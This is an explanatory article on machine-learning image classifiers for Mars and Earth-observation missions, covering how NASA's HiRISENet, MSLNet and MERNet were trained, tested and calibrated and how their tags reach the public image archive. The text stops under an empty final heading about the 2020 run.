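# Machine-learning image classifiers in planetary missions: what operational experience shows about failure and trust

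## What the classifiers do and who acts on their output

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image, or part of one, to one or more named classes, such as crater, dune, cloud or rover wheel. Space missions use classifiers to tag their picture archives, pick out images worth a scientist's time, map terrain, and decide on board a spacecraft what to photograph next or send to Earth. Most classifiers are learned, which means that engineers label a few thousand pictures by hand and run a fitting procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, rather than writing rules for what a crater looks like. The usual design is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which passes an image through layers of small filters and produces a score for each class. NASA had a simpler learned classifier running on an Earth satellite by 2005, and began using CNNs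 on its public archive of Mars images in late 2016.

### Why missions want them

A spacecraft in deep space can send home only a limited amount of data over its radio link, the downlink. Its instruments could collect far more than the link can carry, so operators usually command them to collect only what will fit, as Castano, Mazzoni and colleagues (2006) describe in *Onboard Classifiers for Science Event Detection on a Remote Sensing Spacecraft*. A program that ranks images on board would let an instrument run at its full rate and the spacecraft send only the best images.

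Antenna time on Earth is also scarce. NASA's distant missions share the Deep Space Network, a set of large dishes in California, Spain and Australia. A 2023 audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General found that demand for the network at times exceeded supply by as much as 40 per cent. In mid-2026, according to NASA, the network was serving more than 40 missions with one of its 14 antennas out of action after an accident, and a scheduling team was dividing the hours on the others.

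A signal takes 20 to 40 minutes to travel to Mars and back, according to *How can AI help us explore and understand the universe?* (Wagstaff, 2025), a talk by a computer scientist who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) until 2022. For a rover, the daily timetable matters more than this delay, because operators normally send commands once per sol (a Martian day), early in the sol (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024, *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument*). A rover that finishes a drive at midday is therefore among rocks that nobody on Earth has seen, with hours of daylight and spare battery power but no instructions on where to aim.

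Archives hold too many images for people to search by eye, a problem that more radio bandwidth would not solve. *Deep Mars*, a paper by Wagstaff and colleagues at JPL that introduced the first search of NASA's Mars images by content, reports that there were more than 22 million of them by 2018. Until then a user could search only by mission, instrument, time or target, which the operators knew before the picture was taken. To find out whether an image showed a dune, somebody had to look at it. Wagstaff estimates that a person would need 40 minutes to search one wide image from Mars orbit for fresh craters, and about eight and a half years without a break to search all the images of that kind. HiRISE, the sharpest camera in Mars orbit, took its 100,000th image in October 2025, according to Mars Daily's *HiRISE camera aboard Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter passes 100000 image milestone*, and the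 PDS Imaging Node, the NASA office that keeps the archive, was still adding new batches in September 2026.

### What a wrong answer costs

When a classifier tags images in an archive, a false tag can do little harm. If a dune turns up in a search for craters, the user sees the mistake and moves on. A missing tag is harder to notice because the crater image never appears in the results, though a search by date or location will still find it. Classifiers that do this work include HiRISENet, for images from orbit, and MSLNet, for images from the Curiosity rover. A later one, MERNet, covers the older rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Lu, Zhao and colleagues ran it on 15,601 images in *Content-Based Classification of Mars Exploration Rover Pancam Images*, using 25 classes and allowing several per image.

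Errors matter more when a classifier decides which images a scientist looks at. Wagstaff, Daubar and colleagues (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Observational Biases When Detecting New Impacts*, trained a network to search images from the Context Camera, a wide-view camera in Mars orbit, for the marks of recent meteorite strikes. People then review the highest-ranked candidates and may ask for a closer look with HiRISE, a camera that many scientists want to use. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time or a HiRISE exposure. If the network misses an impact, the discovery is lost and nobody finds out, because nobody reviews the images it ranked low. Engineers similarly read terrain maps before choosing a landing site or a route, so they may catch an error, but only if they have some reason to doubt that part of the map.

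When a classifier runs on board, the spacecraft acts on its output before anyone on Earth has seen the image. JPL gives the example of the Earth Observing-1 satellite (EO-1), which photographed volcanoes such as Etna. If its software found fresh lava, the satellite sent the image down; otherwise it planned an observation of the next target on its list. If the software missed an eruption, the satellite lost the chance to follow it. Φ-Sat-1, a small European Space Agency satellite, used a CNN to recognise images full of cloud, which *Adaptive and Robust Image Processing on CubeSats* (2025) lists among the most common uses of learned classifiers in orbit. If a satellite mistakes a clear image for a cloudy one and deletes it, the image cannot be recovered. Wagstaff cites a 70 per cent cut in data volume from detecting events on board a Mars rover, and warns that the risks and benefits should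 be weighed carefully.

Other software can limit the damage from a bad onboard choice. AEGIS, which picks rocks for a rover's laser to measure, can waste an observation on a patch of soil. It cannot easily damage the rover because, as Francis and colleagues describe, separate flight software blocks any command that would point the instrument unsafely near the sun or fire the laser at the rover's hardware.

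### From photographs of Earth to pictures of Mars

Training a large CNN from scratch takes far more labelled images than any Mars team has. Fine-tuning avoids this problem by further training a network that has already been trained on other images, in this case ordinary photographs from Earth.

Wagstaff, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Mars Image Content Classification* how they built HiRISENet from AlexNet, a well-known network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The early layers of such a network respond to simple features such as edges, spots and textures, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. The same simple features appear in images of Mars, so most of the network is worth keeping. The last layer's outputs stand for the 1,000 original classes, so the team replaced it with a new layer that has eight outputs, including crater, dark dune, slope streak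 and a catch-all "other". They then trained the whole network on several thousand labelled pieces of HiRISE images, with settings that let the new layer change ten times as fast as the old ones. The old layers barely changed during this training, while the new layer learned to connect their outputs with the Martian classes.

A fine-tuned network can still assign only the classes on its list. It has to label anything the team did not think to include as "other" or, worse, as the closest wrong class. Wagstaff and colleagues count choosing the classes among the hard parts of the work, since a rover may encounter something new at any time.

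### Measuring a classifier on 100 invented images

Suppose a camera in orbit has taken 100 images. Twenty show a crater and 80 do not, and a person has labelled them all. These are held-out images, meaning that the engineers kept them out of training and use them only to measure performance. The classifier answers either "crater" or "no crater" for each image. It answers "crater" for 25 images, 16 of which contain one.

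Precision is the share of a classifier's detections that are correct, here 16 out of 25, or 64 per cent. Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier finds, here 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent. Accuracy is the share of all images that it labels correctly, with or without a crater, here 87 per cent. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that labelled every image "no crater" would score 80 per cent. Castano and colleagues define precision and recall in the same way but count pixels, since the EO-1 classifiers label every pixel as water, ice, land, snow or cloud. Their scores are therefore not comparable with scores per image.

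The classifier assigns each of its answers a probability, called its confidence. Operators can set a confidence threshold and withhold every answer below it. NASA's Mars image archive uses 0.9. Suppose that 30 of the answers for the 100 images fall below that threshold. The abstention rate, the share of images for which the answer is withheld, is then 30 per cent. Of the remaining 70 answers, 67 are right. Twelve of the 70 are "crater", and 11 of those are correct, so precision rises from 64 to 92 per cent. Recall falls from 80 to 55 per cent, because the threshold excludes five of the 16 craters that the classifier had found, leaving 11 of the 20.

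Whether it is worth missing some detections to avoid false ones depends on the use. Wagstaff and colleagues accept lower coverage so that archive users can rely on the tags they see. Estlin, Gaines and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer*, made the same choice for AEGIS, setting its rock detector to give fewer false detections even though it would find fewer rocks. A search for new craters has more reason to tolerate false alarms, at least while reviewers have time to check them.

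All this assumes that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. Suppose 20 of the 70 surviving answers have a confidence of about 0.9 and the other 50 about 0.98. If the classifier is well calibrated, 18 of the 20 and 49 of the 50 are right. If only 12 of the 20 were right, the classifier would be overconfident, and a threshold of 0.9 would let through answers that are right only 60% of the time. Modern neural networks are often overconfident. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Answers are grouped by confidence, and the error is the average gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by group size. Here a gap of 0.3 on a fifth of the images gives an error of 0.06, if all the other answers are as reliable as their confidence implies.

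Calibration corrects a network's confidence scores. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all the network's raw scores by one number before converting them to probabilities. Engineers choose that number using labelled images outside the training set. The top-scoring class stays the same, so only the confidence in each answer changes. If the network was overconfident, its confidences fall, more answers drop below the threshold, and the classifier abstains more often.

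Classifiers become less reliable under domain shift, which is a difference between the images they were trained on and those they process in use. For example, if the camera photographs a colder region where frost covers the ground, 20 of the 100 images might still show craters, but the classifier might find only eight because frosted craters look unlike those in the training set. Label shift is the form of domain shift in which the classes become more or less frequent. If the ground is free of frost but only four of the 100 images show craters, a classifier with no threshold and the same error rates as before finds three of the four and raises about 11 false alarms among the other 96 images. Its precision falls from 64 per cent to 3 out of 14, or 21 per cent, only because craters are rarer. Searches for rare features across a whole planet have the same problem, and in an unlabelled archive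 people can detect the drop in precision only by checking a sample by hand.

### Learned classifiers and hand-set rules

Press offices use "AI" for very different programs. JPL's *AI Is Helping Scientists Discover Fresh Craters on Mars* (2020) uses it for the learned crater classifier. JPL's *Perseverance's SuperCam Uses AEGIS For the First Time* (2022) uses it for AEGIS, which is engineered image analysis and does not learn from labelled examples. Its Rockster program finds rocks by detecting sharp changes in brightness, joining them into outlines and closing the gaps. AEGIS then ranks the outlined objects by size, brightness, shape and distance, with weights that the operators choose. The research review *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (Momennasab, 2021) nevertheless classes AEGIS as machine learning, together with the Perseverance rover's route-checking software, which works from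 the geometry of wheels and ground. More recently, "AI" has also been used for the generative AI that planned two Perseverance drives in December 2025, described in Mars Daily's *Perseverance rover completes landmark AI guided trek across Jezero rim*.

EO-1 carried both a hand-written and a learned classifier for telling snow, water, ice and land apart. To write the first, a scientist plotted the light from 175 sample pixels in a spreadsheet, picked ratios and cut-off values by eye, looked at the mistakes and added rules, ending with a sequence of twenty steps. Castano and colleagues also fitted a support vector machine, a learned classifier that in this simple form multiplies each of 11 colour bands by a weight and adds up the results. Both programs are short pieces of arithmetic based on examples, and they differ in whether a person or a fitting procedure set the numbers.

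When AEGIS makes a bad choice, operators can trace it to a particular rule and change a setting in the next set of commands. To correct a CNN, they usually need new labelled images and must retrain the network. Retraining changes millions of parameters at once, so every class has to be tested again. Rockster also produces no probability, so calibration does not apply to it. Estlin and colleagues planned to upload a learned alternative to Curiosity, TextureCam, which classifies surfaces by their visual texture, if the rover's memory allowed. JPL's current description of AEGIS lists only Rockster as its rock detector.

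Some systems combine a hand-designed filter with a trained network. In HiRISENet's case, the filter takes a HiRISE image, which can cover a strip 60 kilometres long, and cuts out the patches that stand out from their surroundings. The network classifies only those patches, so a crater that the filter misses gets no tag, however good the network is.

The table lists the main systems. Wagstaff and colleagues date the first archive tags to late 2016, while *Content-based Search of Large Image Archives at PDS Imaging Node* gives 2017. Dynamic Targeting steers a satellite's camera away from cloud. JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) describes it as still in testing.

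| System | Years of use | Learned? | Where it runs | What its output decides | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiRISENet | From late 2016 | Yes | Ground | Which features in Mars orbital images appear in a search by class | The person searching |
| MSLNet | From late 2016 | Yes | Ground | Which Curiosity images appear in a search by class | The person searching |
| MERNet | From 2021 | Yes | Ground | Which Spirit and Opportunity images appear in a search by class | The person searching |
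| Fresh-crater classifier | From 2020 | Yes | Ground | Which possible new craters scientists review first | Scientists, then the HiRISE camera |
| SPOC (terrain maps) | From 2016 | Yes | Ground | Terrain classes used to assess landing sites and wheel slip | Engineers who use the maps |
| EO-1 onboard classifiers | 2003–2017 | Some learned, some hand-built | On board | Which images to send; what to photograph next | Nobody before the satellite acts |
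| Φ-Sat-1 cloud detector | From 2020 | Yes | On board | Which images to send | Nobody before the satellite acts |
| Dynamic Targeting on the satellite CogniSAT-6 | Flight tests from July 2025 | Yes, for cloud detection | On board | Where the camera points about a minute later | Nobody before the satellite acts |
| AEGIS | Opportunity 2010–2018; Curiosity from 2016; Perseverance from 2022 | No | On board | Which rock an instrument measures | Onboard safety checks before; the science team after |

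## What tests on labelled images showed before release

Before HiRISENet, MSLNet and MERNet tagged any of NASA's archive, their developers at JPL tested them on images labelled by hand. The average scores were good, but the scores for rare features were much worse, as were some of the scores for places that a rover reached late in its mission. How far these scores can be trusted depends on who labelled the images and which ones the team held out for testing.

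### Labels and held-out images

For the 2021 version of HiRISENet, Wagstaff and colleagues cut 10,815 patches from 232 HiRISE images. Three volunteers labelled each patch as one of eight classes. Four of the classes are craters, slope streaks, bright dunes and dark dunes, and a fifth, "other", covers everything that fits no other class. The remaining three were new in this version. Impact ejecta is the debris that a meteorite throws out when it hits. "Spiders" are pits with troughs radiating from them, which form near the south pole as carbon dioxide gas bursts through ice. "Swiss cheese" is ground full of pits where sunlight has turned ice to gas. In a round of labelling that sought out the three new classes, the volunteers disagreed about roughly 30 per cent of the patches, and a reviewer had to choose the label.

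The volunteers counted a crater only if it was at least a fifth as wide as the picture and at least half of its rim was visible. Each patch got one label even if it contained several features, so they used a priority list with impact ejecta at the top and craters near the bottom, just ahead of "other". They therefore labelled a fresh crater surrounded by debris "impact ejecta" rather than "crater".

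People mislabel images even when they have rules to follow. *Improved Content-Based Image Classifiers for the PDS Image Atlas*, a short 2019 paper by Lu, Wagstaff and colleagues, reviewed the errors of an earlier HiRISENet and found that mistakes in the labels were partly responsible. People had overlooked some craters and marked some worn ones as "other". The team rechecked the crater labels in the whole data set.

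For MSLNet, the team drew 2,900 photographs at random from Curiosity's first 2,224 sols. They come from Mastcam, a pair of cameras on the rover's mast, and MAHLI, a close-up camera on its arm. A mission scientist proposed an initial list of classes, and the team added to it by browsing 1,600 images that a program had sorted with the oddest first. The final list had 19 classes, from "layered rock" to "wheel tracks". Again, three volunteers labelled each image and experts settled the disagreements.

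According to the published description of the data, *MSL Curiosity Rover Images with Science and Engineering Classes*, the team then used an error analysis to correct some labels. This removes mistakes, but if the team analysed the classifier's own errors, it also makes the classifier's measured accuracy slightly too high, because nobody rechecks wrong labels that match the classifier's output.

The 19-class network is one part of MSLNet. In use, MSLNet passes any image that this network labels "other rover part" to the 2018 network, which can distinguish more of the parts. The 2021 scores are for the 19-class network alone.

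Lu and colleagues built MERNet on 3,004 images from Pancam, the science camera on Spirit and Opportunity. Volunteers labelled the images on Zooniverse, a website for sorting research data. They could give an image any number of the 25 classes, since one view may show soil, sky and part of the rover. *MER Opportunity and Spirit Rovers Pancam Images Labeled Data Set* (2020) explains that the team took a fifth of the suitable images from every site to make the sample represent the archive.

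The developers divided each data set into three sets. They trained the network on the training images, used the validation images to choose settings and to calibrate, and kept the test images for the final score only. They also made rotated, flipped or otherwise altered copies of the training images to give the networks more variety, which increased Curiosity's training set from 2,000 images to 5,920. The table does not count these copies.

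| Classifier | Classes | Training images | Validation images | Test images | How the team split them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiRISENet | 8 | 6,997 | 2,025 | 1,793 | All patches from one HiRISE image stay together |
| MSLNet | 19 | 2,000 (sols 1–948) | 300 (sols 949–1,920) | 600 (sols 1,921–2,224) | By date |
| MERNet | 25 | 1,806 | 456 | 742 | All images from one site stay together |

### Testing MSLNet on later sols

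A rover may photograph the same rock several times from almost the same spot. If the team had split the Curiosity images at random, near-copies of some training images would have landed in the test set, and the network could have scored well by memorizing the training images. Splitting by sol largely prevents this. It also matches how the archive grows, which is the reason *Deep Mars* gives for it. A classifier trained on the images available today has to tag the ones that arrive next.

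MSLNet correctly classified 99.6 per cent of the training images, 78.3 per cent of the validation images, which came from later sols, and 74.5 per cent of the test images, which came from the latest sols. Wagstaff and colleagues describe a gradual decline in accuracy as the rover drove to new places, and suggest label shift as a possible cause.

Taken alone, these three figures are weaker evidence of a decline than they look. The 99.6 per cent mostly measures how well the network memorised its training images. To separate the effect of memorisation from that of time, the team would have needed held-out images from sols 1 to 948, and the split has none. With samples of 300 and 600 images, the further drop from 78.3 to 74.5 per cent could be due to chance.

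The first MSLNet, from 2018, provides better evidence of a decline on later images. That network had 24 classes, mostly rover parts, and larger held-out sets. It scored 72.8 per cent on 1,640 images from sols 182 to 564 and 66.7 per cent on 1,305 images from sols 565 to 1,060, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. But scores do not always decline. *Interactive Mars Image Content-Based Search with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Vasu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports results for two more recent network designs trained on the 2021 images with the same split. ResNet18 fell from 83.0 per cent on the validation sols to 79.5 on the test sols, while VGG19 hardly changed, from 81.6 to 81.3.

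The mix of classes changed along the route. Light-toned veins, which interest scientists as traces of past water, appear in 11 of the 2,000 training images and 27 of the 600 test images, a share about eight times as large. "Artifact", the class for poor or incomplete images, rose from 11 per cent of the training images to 22 per cent of the test images. Loose rocks (called "float rocks") fell from 74 training images to one test image.

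Splitting by sol also exposed a flaw in the training images. When Lu and colleagues examined the first MSLNet's validation errors in 2019, drill holes were the most common source. All 36 drill-hole images in the training set showed the same hole, so the network had not been trained on any other. A random split would probably have put images of every hole in both the training and validation sets, hiding the problem. The same paper reports that keeping the network's first four layers fixed during fine-tuning, which preserved what they had learned from photographs of Earth, raised test accuracy from 66.7 to 76.9 per cent.

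Validation results can mislead even when the validation images come from later sols than the training images. In 2018 the team tried training a separate network for each of Curiosity's three cameras instead of one for all of them. Validation accuracy rose from 72.8 to 83.7 per cent, but accuracy on the test images, which came from even later sols, fell from 66.7 to 50.2 per cent. *Deep Mars* gives two likely reasons: the uneven mix of classes, and changes in what the mission photographed and the settings it used.

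### Calibration and its cost

Because the archive's threshold depends on reliable confidences, the team measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of each classifier. To write it as a formula, sort *n* answers into *M* groups by confidence. Let |*B*ₘ| be the number of answers in group *m*, acc(*B*ₘ) the share of them that are right and conf(*B*ₘ) their average confidence. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

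MSLNet's ECE was 0.142, which means that its confidence was off by about 14 percentage points on average.

Temperature scaling reduces this error with a single number, the temperature *T*. If an image gets the raw scores *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, one for each of *K* classes, the calibrated probability of class *k* is

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j/T}}$$

Setting *T* = 1 leaves the network's output unchanged, and a larger *T* brings the probabilities closer together. The team chooses the *T* that makes the correct labels of the validation images as probable as possible.

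Suppose a patch scores 4 for "crater", 1 for "dark dune" and 0 for "other", leaving aside the remaining classes. At *T* = 1 the confidence in "crater" is 0.94, and the archive shows the tag. At *T* = 1.31, the value that Lu and colleagues found for HiRISENet in 2019, the confidence falls to 0.87 and the archive does not show the tag.

For the 2021 HiRISENet, Wagstaff and colleagues compared temperature scaling with three more flexible methods. The most flexible, matrix scaling, recalculates each class's score as a weighted mix of all the scores plus a constant. With eight classes, this takes 72 adjustable numbers, compared with one for temperature scaling, and it can change the answer as well as the confidence. On the validation images, matrix scaling raised overall accuracy from 88.6 to 90.3 per cent. It withheld 24 per cent of answers, and 97.7 per cent of those above the threshold were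 right, compared with 31 per cent withheld and 97.3 per cent right for temperature scaling. The team chose matrix scaling, and on the test images HiRISENet withheld 20 per cent of its answers and got 96.7 per cent of those above the threshold right.

MSLNet was calibrated with temperature scaling because the computation needed for matrix scaling grows with the square of the number of classes. Matrix scaling would also have been risky because 19 classes would need 380 adjustable numbers, and only 300 validation images were available to fit them.

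The next table follows the 600 MSLNet test images, with counts worked out from the published percentages.

| | Answers shown | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 600 | 447 | 153 | 0 |
| Threshold of 0.9, before calibration | 383 | 334 | 49 | 217 |
| Threshold of 0.9, after calibration | 289 | 261 | 28 | 311 |

Calibration removed 21 wrong answers and 73 right ones. All 94 had started with a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 78 per cent were right, so the network had clearly been overconfident about them. The team had decided that reliable tags mattered more than coverage, though losing so many right answers would not suit someone who wants every picture of a wheel.

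Calibration lowered the ECE to 0.08, which is still far from zero. Part of the problem is again that the test images were taken later. On the validation sols, which the team had used to choose the temperature, 96.5 per cent of the answers above the threshold were right. On the later test sols, 90.3 per cent were right, so the error rate nearly tripled. A temperature chosen on one part of the rover's route may therefore work less well on the next.

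### Classes that fail behind a good average

Before calibration, HiRISENet classified 92.8 per cent of the test patches correctly. A program that always answered "other" would have scored 81.1 per cent, and "other" is the one class that the archive leaves out of its tags. Only about 339 of the 1,793 test patches show something that a user might search for. The 2018 version also had high overall accuracy, at 90.6 per cent, but it missed both slope streaks in its test set.

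In the 2021 test, HiRISENet did worst on spiders. With the threshold on, it found only one of the 42 in the test set, a recall of 0.02. Wagstaff and colleagues compared the images and found that the spiders in the test set looked extremely different from those in the validation set. Even the people labelling them had trouble recognising the two as the same phenomenon.

The spider class is broad. It covers both the pits with radiating troughs and the fans of material that the wind spreads from a gas eruption, according to the data set's description, *Mars orbital image (HiRISE) labeled data set version 3.2*. The team put all the patches from the extra round of labelling into the training and validation sets, so that it could measure its progress against an unchanged test set. That is a sensible way to compare versions, but it may have made matters worse by leaving the test set with a kind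 of spider that was rare or absent in the training set.

HiRISENet's precision for impact ejecta was 0.18, so more than four in five of its ejecta detections were wrong. The data set has only 74 examples of ejecta. The network often confused ejecta with craters, and calibration increased this confusion, though it corrected two patches that the network had mistaken for spiders. The labelling rule probably contributes to the confusion, since a patch with a crater in the middle changes class if the labeller sees debris around it.

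For MSLNet, the team summarised each class with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. Ten of the 19 classes scored above 0.6 and four scored below 0.2, including float rocks and wheel tracks. Wagstaff and colleagues warn against relying on these low scores, because the test set has only one image of each low-scoring class and recall could therefore only be 0 or 100 per cent.

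MERNet checks each image for 25 classes in a fixed order, and each decision can take account of the earlier ones. This is useful because some features occur together. When a rover digs a trench, for example, it often exposes bright soil. Because an image can belong to several classes, each class also needs a separate calibration, with its own temperature and an added constant (Platt scaling). The table shows selected calibrated results at the 0.9 threshold.

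| MERNet class | Share of images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil | 96.2% | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Sky | 31.8% | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Spherules (small round grains) | 28.9% | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Rover tracks | 10.0% | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Miscellaneous rocks | 8.3% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rover deck | 7.4% | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| Soil trench | 1.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Arm hardware | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ten of the 25 classes had zero precision and zero recall, both before and after calibration. Zero recall means that a search for the class would have found none of its test images. Zero precision could mean that all the detections were wrong or that none passed the threshold, and Lu and colleagues do not distinguish between the two. They attribute the failures to the very small number of examples. That is plausible for arm hardware, which had four images in the entire data set, but it explains less about miscellaneous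 rocks, which had 249, more than the rover deck. "Miscellaneous rocks" and "other hardware", which also scored zero, are leftover categories whose members need not look alike, so more examples might not help much.

The calibration error can be misleading here too. After calibration, arm hardware had the lowest ECE of all 25 classes, 0.006, but the class is so rare that a network can assign it a probability near zero in every image and be almost perfectly calibrated without ever detecting it. Where MERNet did work, calibration again reduced recall, which fell from 0.25 to 0.12 for spherules while precision rose from 0.88 to 0.90.

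### A network that shows its evidence

Users cannot learn from these scores why an image received its tag. Vasu and colleagues tried to provide explanations with Proto-MSLNet, a version of MSLNet that classifies an image by comparing it with training images and can display those comparisons. They adapted it from ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues published in 2019.

An ordinary CNN passes the features it extracts from an image straight to a final layer, which scores the classes. Proto-MSLNet adds a layer in between, with ten prototypes for each of the 19 classes. A prototype is a list of numbers that describes a small piece of an image, such as the rim of a wheel. The network compares every piece of a new image with every prototype and records how close the best match is. To score each class, the final layer multiplies each similarity score by a weight and adds up the results. The weights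 can be negative, so a match may count against a class.

At regular intervals during training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest piece of a training image, so every prototype corresponds to a picture that a person can look at. For any answer, the network can show the part of the new image that matched, the training image it matched, the similarity and the weight.

Training minimises a total of four terms:

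$$L=\mathrm{CrsEnt}+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{Clst}+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{Sep}+\lambda_3\,\mathrm{Div}$$

CrsEnt is the usual penalty for wrong answers. Clst pulls at least one piece of each training image towards a prototype of its own class, and Sep pushes the pieces away from the prototypes of other classes. The λs weight the terms. With these terms alone, many prototypes looked alike or came from the same photograph, so Vasu and colleagues added Div, which rewards variety within a class. Adding Div raised test accuracy by about two percentage points.

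In the main comparison, made without the Div term and with ResNet18 as the underlying network, the extra layer lowered accuracy over all 600 test images from 79.5 to 74.8 per cent. Above the 0.9 threshold, accuracy fell from 86.3 to 83.0 per cent, a drop of 3.3 points, although the paper's text gives about 2.5. The abstention rate rose from 15.5 to 24.5 per cent. Above the threshold, the ordinary network tagged about 438 images correctly and 69 wrongly, and the prototype version 376 correctly and 77 wrongly, so users would have had fewer tags and more wrong ones.

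Calibration made the prototype networks much more reliable, but also made them withhold many more answers. Of the answers above the threshold, 92 to 95 per cent were right, but 54 to 66 per cent of all answers fell below it. The best network, built on VGG19, would have shown about 277 answers, 14 of them wrong. On the same test set, the calibrated MSLNet of 2021 showed 289, 28 of them wrong, so a prototype network is not necessarily worse than the classifier it was meant to replace. It is unclear how much the prototypes themselves reduce accuracy after calibration, because Vasu and colleagues give no calibrated scores for ordinary VGG19 and ResNet18 networks.

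In one example, Proto-MSLNet labelled a picture of the sun as "night sky". Its three closest matches were all areas of empty sky, which the two classes have in common. The display therefore showed that the network was responding to the background, which a confidence score alone would not have shown. When the network labelled another picture of the sun correctly, the best matches were bright and round. The training set had only 16 original night-sky images, and the ten prototypes for that class came from about four of them. Adding the Div term made these prototypes noticeably more varied.

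The network can also classify an image correctly for poor reasons. Only 10 to 15 per cent of the test images of layered rock had matches from their own class among the evidence, which suggests that the network was relying on layered rock's resemblance to other kinds of ground. The display also showed that the "wheel" and "wheel joint" classes overlap, because the camera sees the wheels from only a few angles.

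Vasu and colleagues also propose using the method to find wrong labels, but they describe only one case, from a data set other than the Curiosity images. The image was labelled "impact ejecta" but showed both ejecta and a bright dune, and the network had matched it to two bright-dune prototypes. They call the label an error, but it would have been correct under the HiRISE rules, which give ejecta priority. If the image came from the HiRISE data set, the real fault was allowing only one label per image.

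The 2024 paper reports no user study, so it does not show whether any of this helps people decide which tags to trust. Vasu and colleagues planned a study to find out how many prototypes to display and how much feedback people would give. They also designed a button for reporting wrong tags or bad evidence. No such study seems to have appeared since. In the 2025 talk, Wagstaff, a co-author of the paper, described the archive search in terms of the 2018 and 2021 classifiers and did not mention Proto-MSLNet.

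### Newer networks and unvisited ground

Rare classes remain hard to classify even with better networks. *Mars-Bench* (Purohit, Gajera and colleagues, 2025) assembled 20 Mars data sets, including the ones behind HiRISENet and MSLNet, and tested five network designs on the nine that involve classifying images. It merged the 2018 and 2021 Curiosity images into 36 classes and dropped "other rover part" as too ambiguous. The average F1 score, weighted by class size, was 0.84 for the HiRISE patches and 0.77 for the Curiosity images. The Curiosity score is not directly comparable with MSLNet's because *Mars-Bench* changed the classes and used its own split of the older images.

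With standard training, one of the newer networks misclassified every "arm cover" image, and another misclassified every image of impact ejecta. Purohit and colleagues tried three remedies. Giving rare classes more weight in training raised accuracy on arm covers from zero to 50 per cent for one network, but it lowered the average F1 score for the Curiosity images from 0.77 to 0.58. Discarding images of the common classes until all classes were equally frequent did far more harm. Accuracy on "ground", the largest class, fell from 72 to 3 per cent in one case, and accuracy on arm covers rose almost not at all. Adding altered copies of rare images helped some network designs but not others.

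Two general-purpose AI models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o Mini, were also tested on 500 of the Curiosity images. They had a written definition of each class but no Mars-specific training, and got 43 and 42 per cent right. Both were small models even in early 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so these scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

Most of the data sets in *Mars-Bench* lack coordinates, so researchers cannot train a network on one region of Mars and test how well it tags new images from another. More data of the same kind would not fix this. HiRISENet's split keeps patches from the same image together, but it could still put one image of a dune field in the training set and another image of the same field in the test set.

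MERNet's test comes closest to testing a classifier on new terrain, because its test images come from sites absent from the training data. It is also the easiest case, because Spirit and Opportunity have stopped working. Their archive will gain no new sites, so a sample from every site can represent the whole archive.

MSLNet's accuracy of 90.3 per cent on Curiosity images was measured on a volunteer-labelled test set that covers about 300 sols and ends at sol 2,224, in November 2018. The rover has driven a long way since, and the classifier's accuracy on images of new terrain is unknown until somebody checks a sample of them. *Deep Mars* had recommended doing this periodically and retraining the classifier with the results.

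## What happened when the classifiers ran on NASA's full Mars image archive

In 2020 JPL ran new versions of HiRISENet and MSLNet on more than a million images from Mars. Almost none of these images had labels, so the developers could not count how many of the tags were right. They could only look for signs of errors, such as a polar feature tagged far from the pole.

The tags appear in the Image Atlas, the search page of NASA's public archive of planetary data, the Planetary Data System (PDS). The first tags went online in late 2016 or in 2017. Several of the team's abstracts, including *Content-based Classification of Mars Imagery for the PDS Image Atlas* (2019), give the later date, but *Deep Mars* has counts of searches for the classes from January 2017 onwards, which fits the earlier date better.

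### How images get their tags

The classifiers process the images before anyone searches the Atlas, and a program called Apache Solr indexes the results together with each image's date, camera and other details. *Browsing the PDS Image Archive with the Imaging Atlas and Apache Solr* (Grimes, Padams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a search for wheels, which returns every Curiosity image whose class field contains "wheel". Users can pick a class from a list on the web page, and programmers can run the same search from a script.

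A Curiosity image gets one tag for the whole picture. In a HiRISE image, the network tags "landmarks", the patches that the hand-designed filter cuts out. Users can therefore search for images with at least a certain number of craters, and the Atlas draws a box around each crater.

In the first release, the 0.9 threshold applied only to HiRISE. For Curiosity, the Atlas stored a class for 3.7 million images regardless of confidence and gave users a slider to set their own threshold. Some of those images came from Navcam, the rover's navigation cameras, although MSLNet's training images came only from Mastcam and MAHLI. By 2021 the developers described 0.9 as the threshold for both classifiers and named only Mastcam and MAHLI as MSLNet's cameras. They seem to have dropped Navcam but do not give a reason.

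Missions deliver new images to the archive in batches, typically every three months. In 2018 the team was still connecting the classifiers to the software that loads these batches. By 2021 that software automatically ran the classifiers on every new delivery and added the tags. This keeps the search up to date, but a network trained on images from Curiosity's first 948 sols still tags the rover's new images. In August 2026 the PDS Imaging Node released Curiosity images up to sol 4,843, more than twice as far into the mission as the last image in MSLNet's test set.

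*Deep Mars* had anticipated this problem for Curiosity but not for HiRISE, which surveys the whole planet from a fixed orbit, so its mix of images should not change as a rover's does. But the 2020 run showed that HiRISENet's labelled images had never matched the archive.

### The 2020 run

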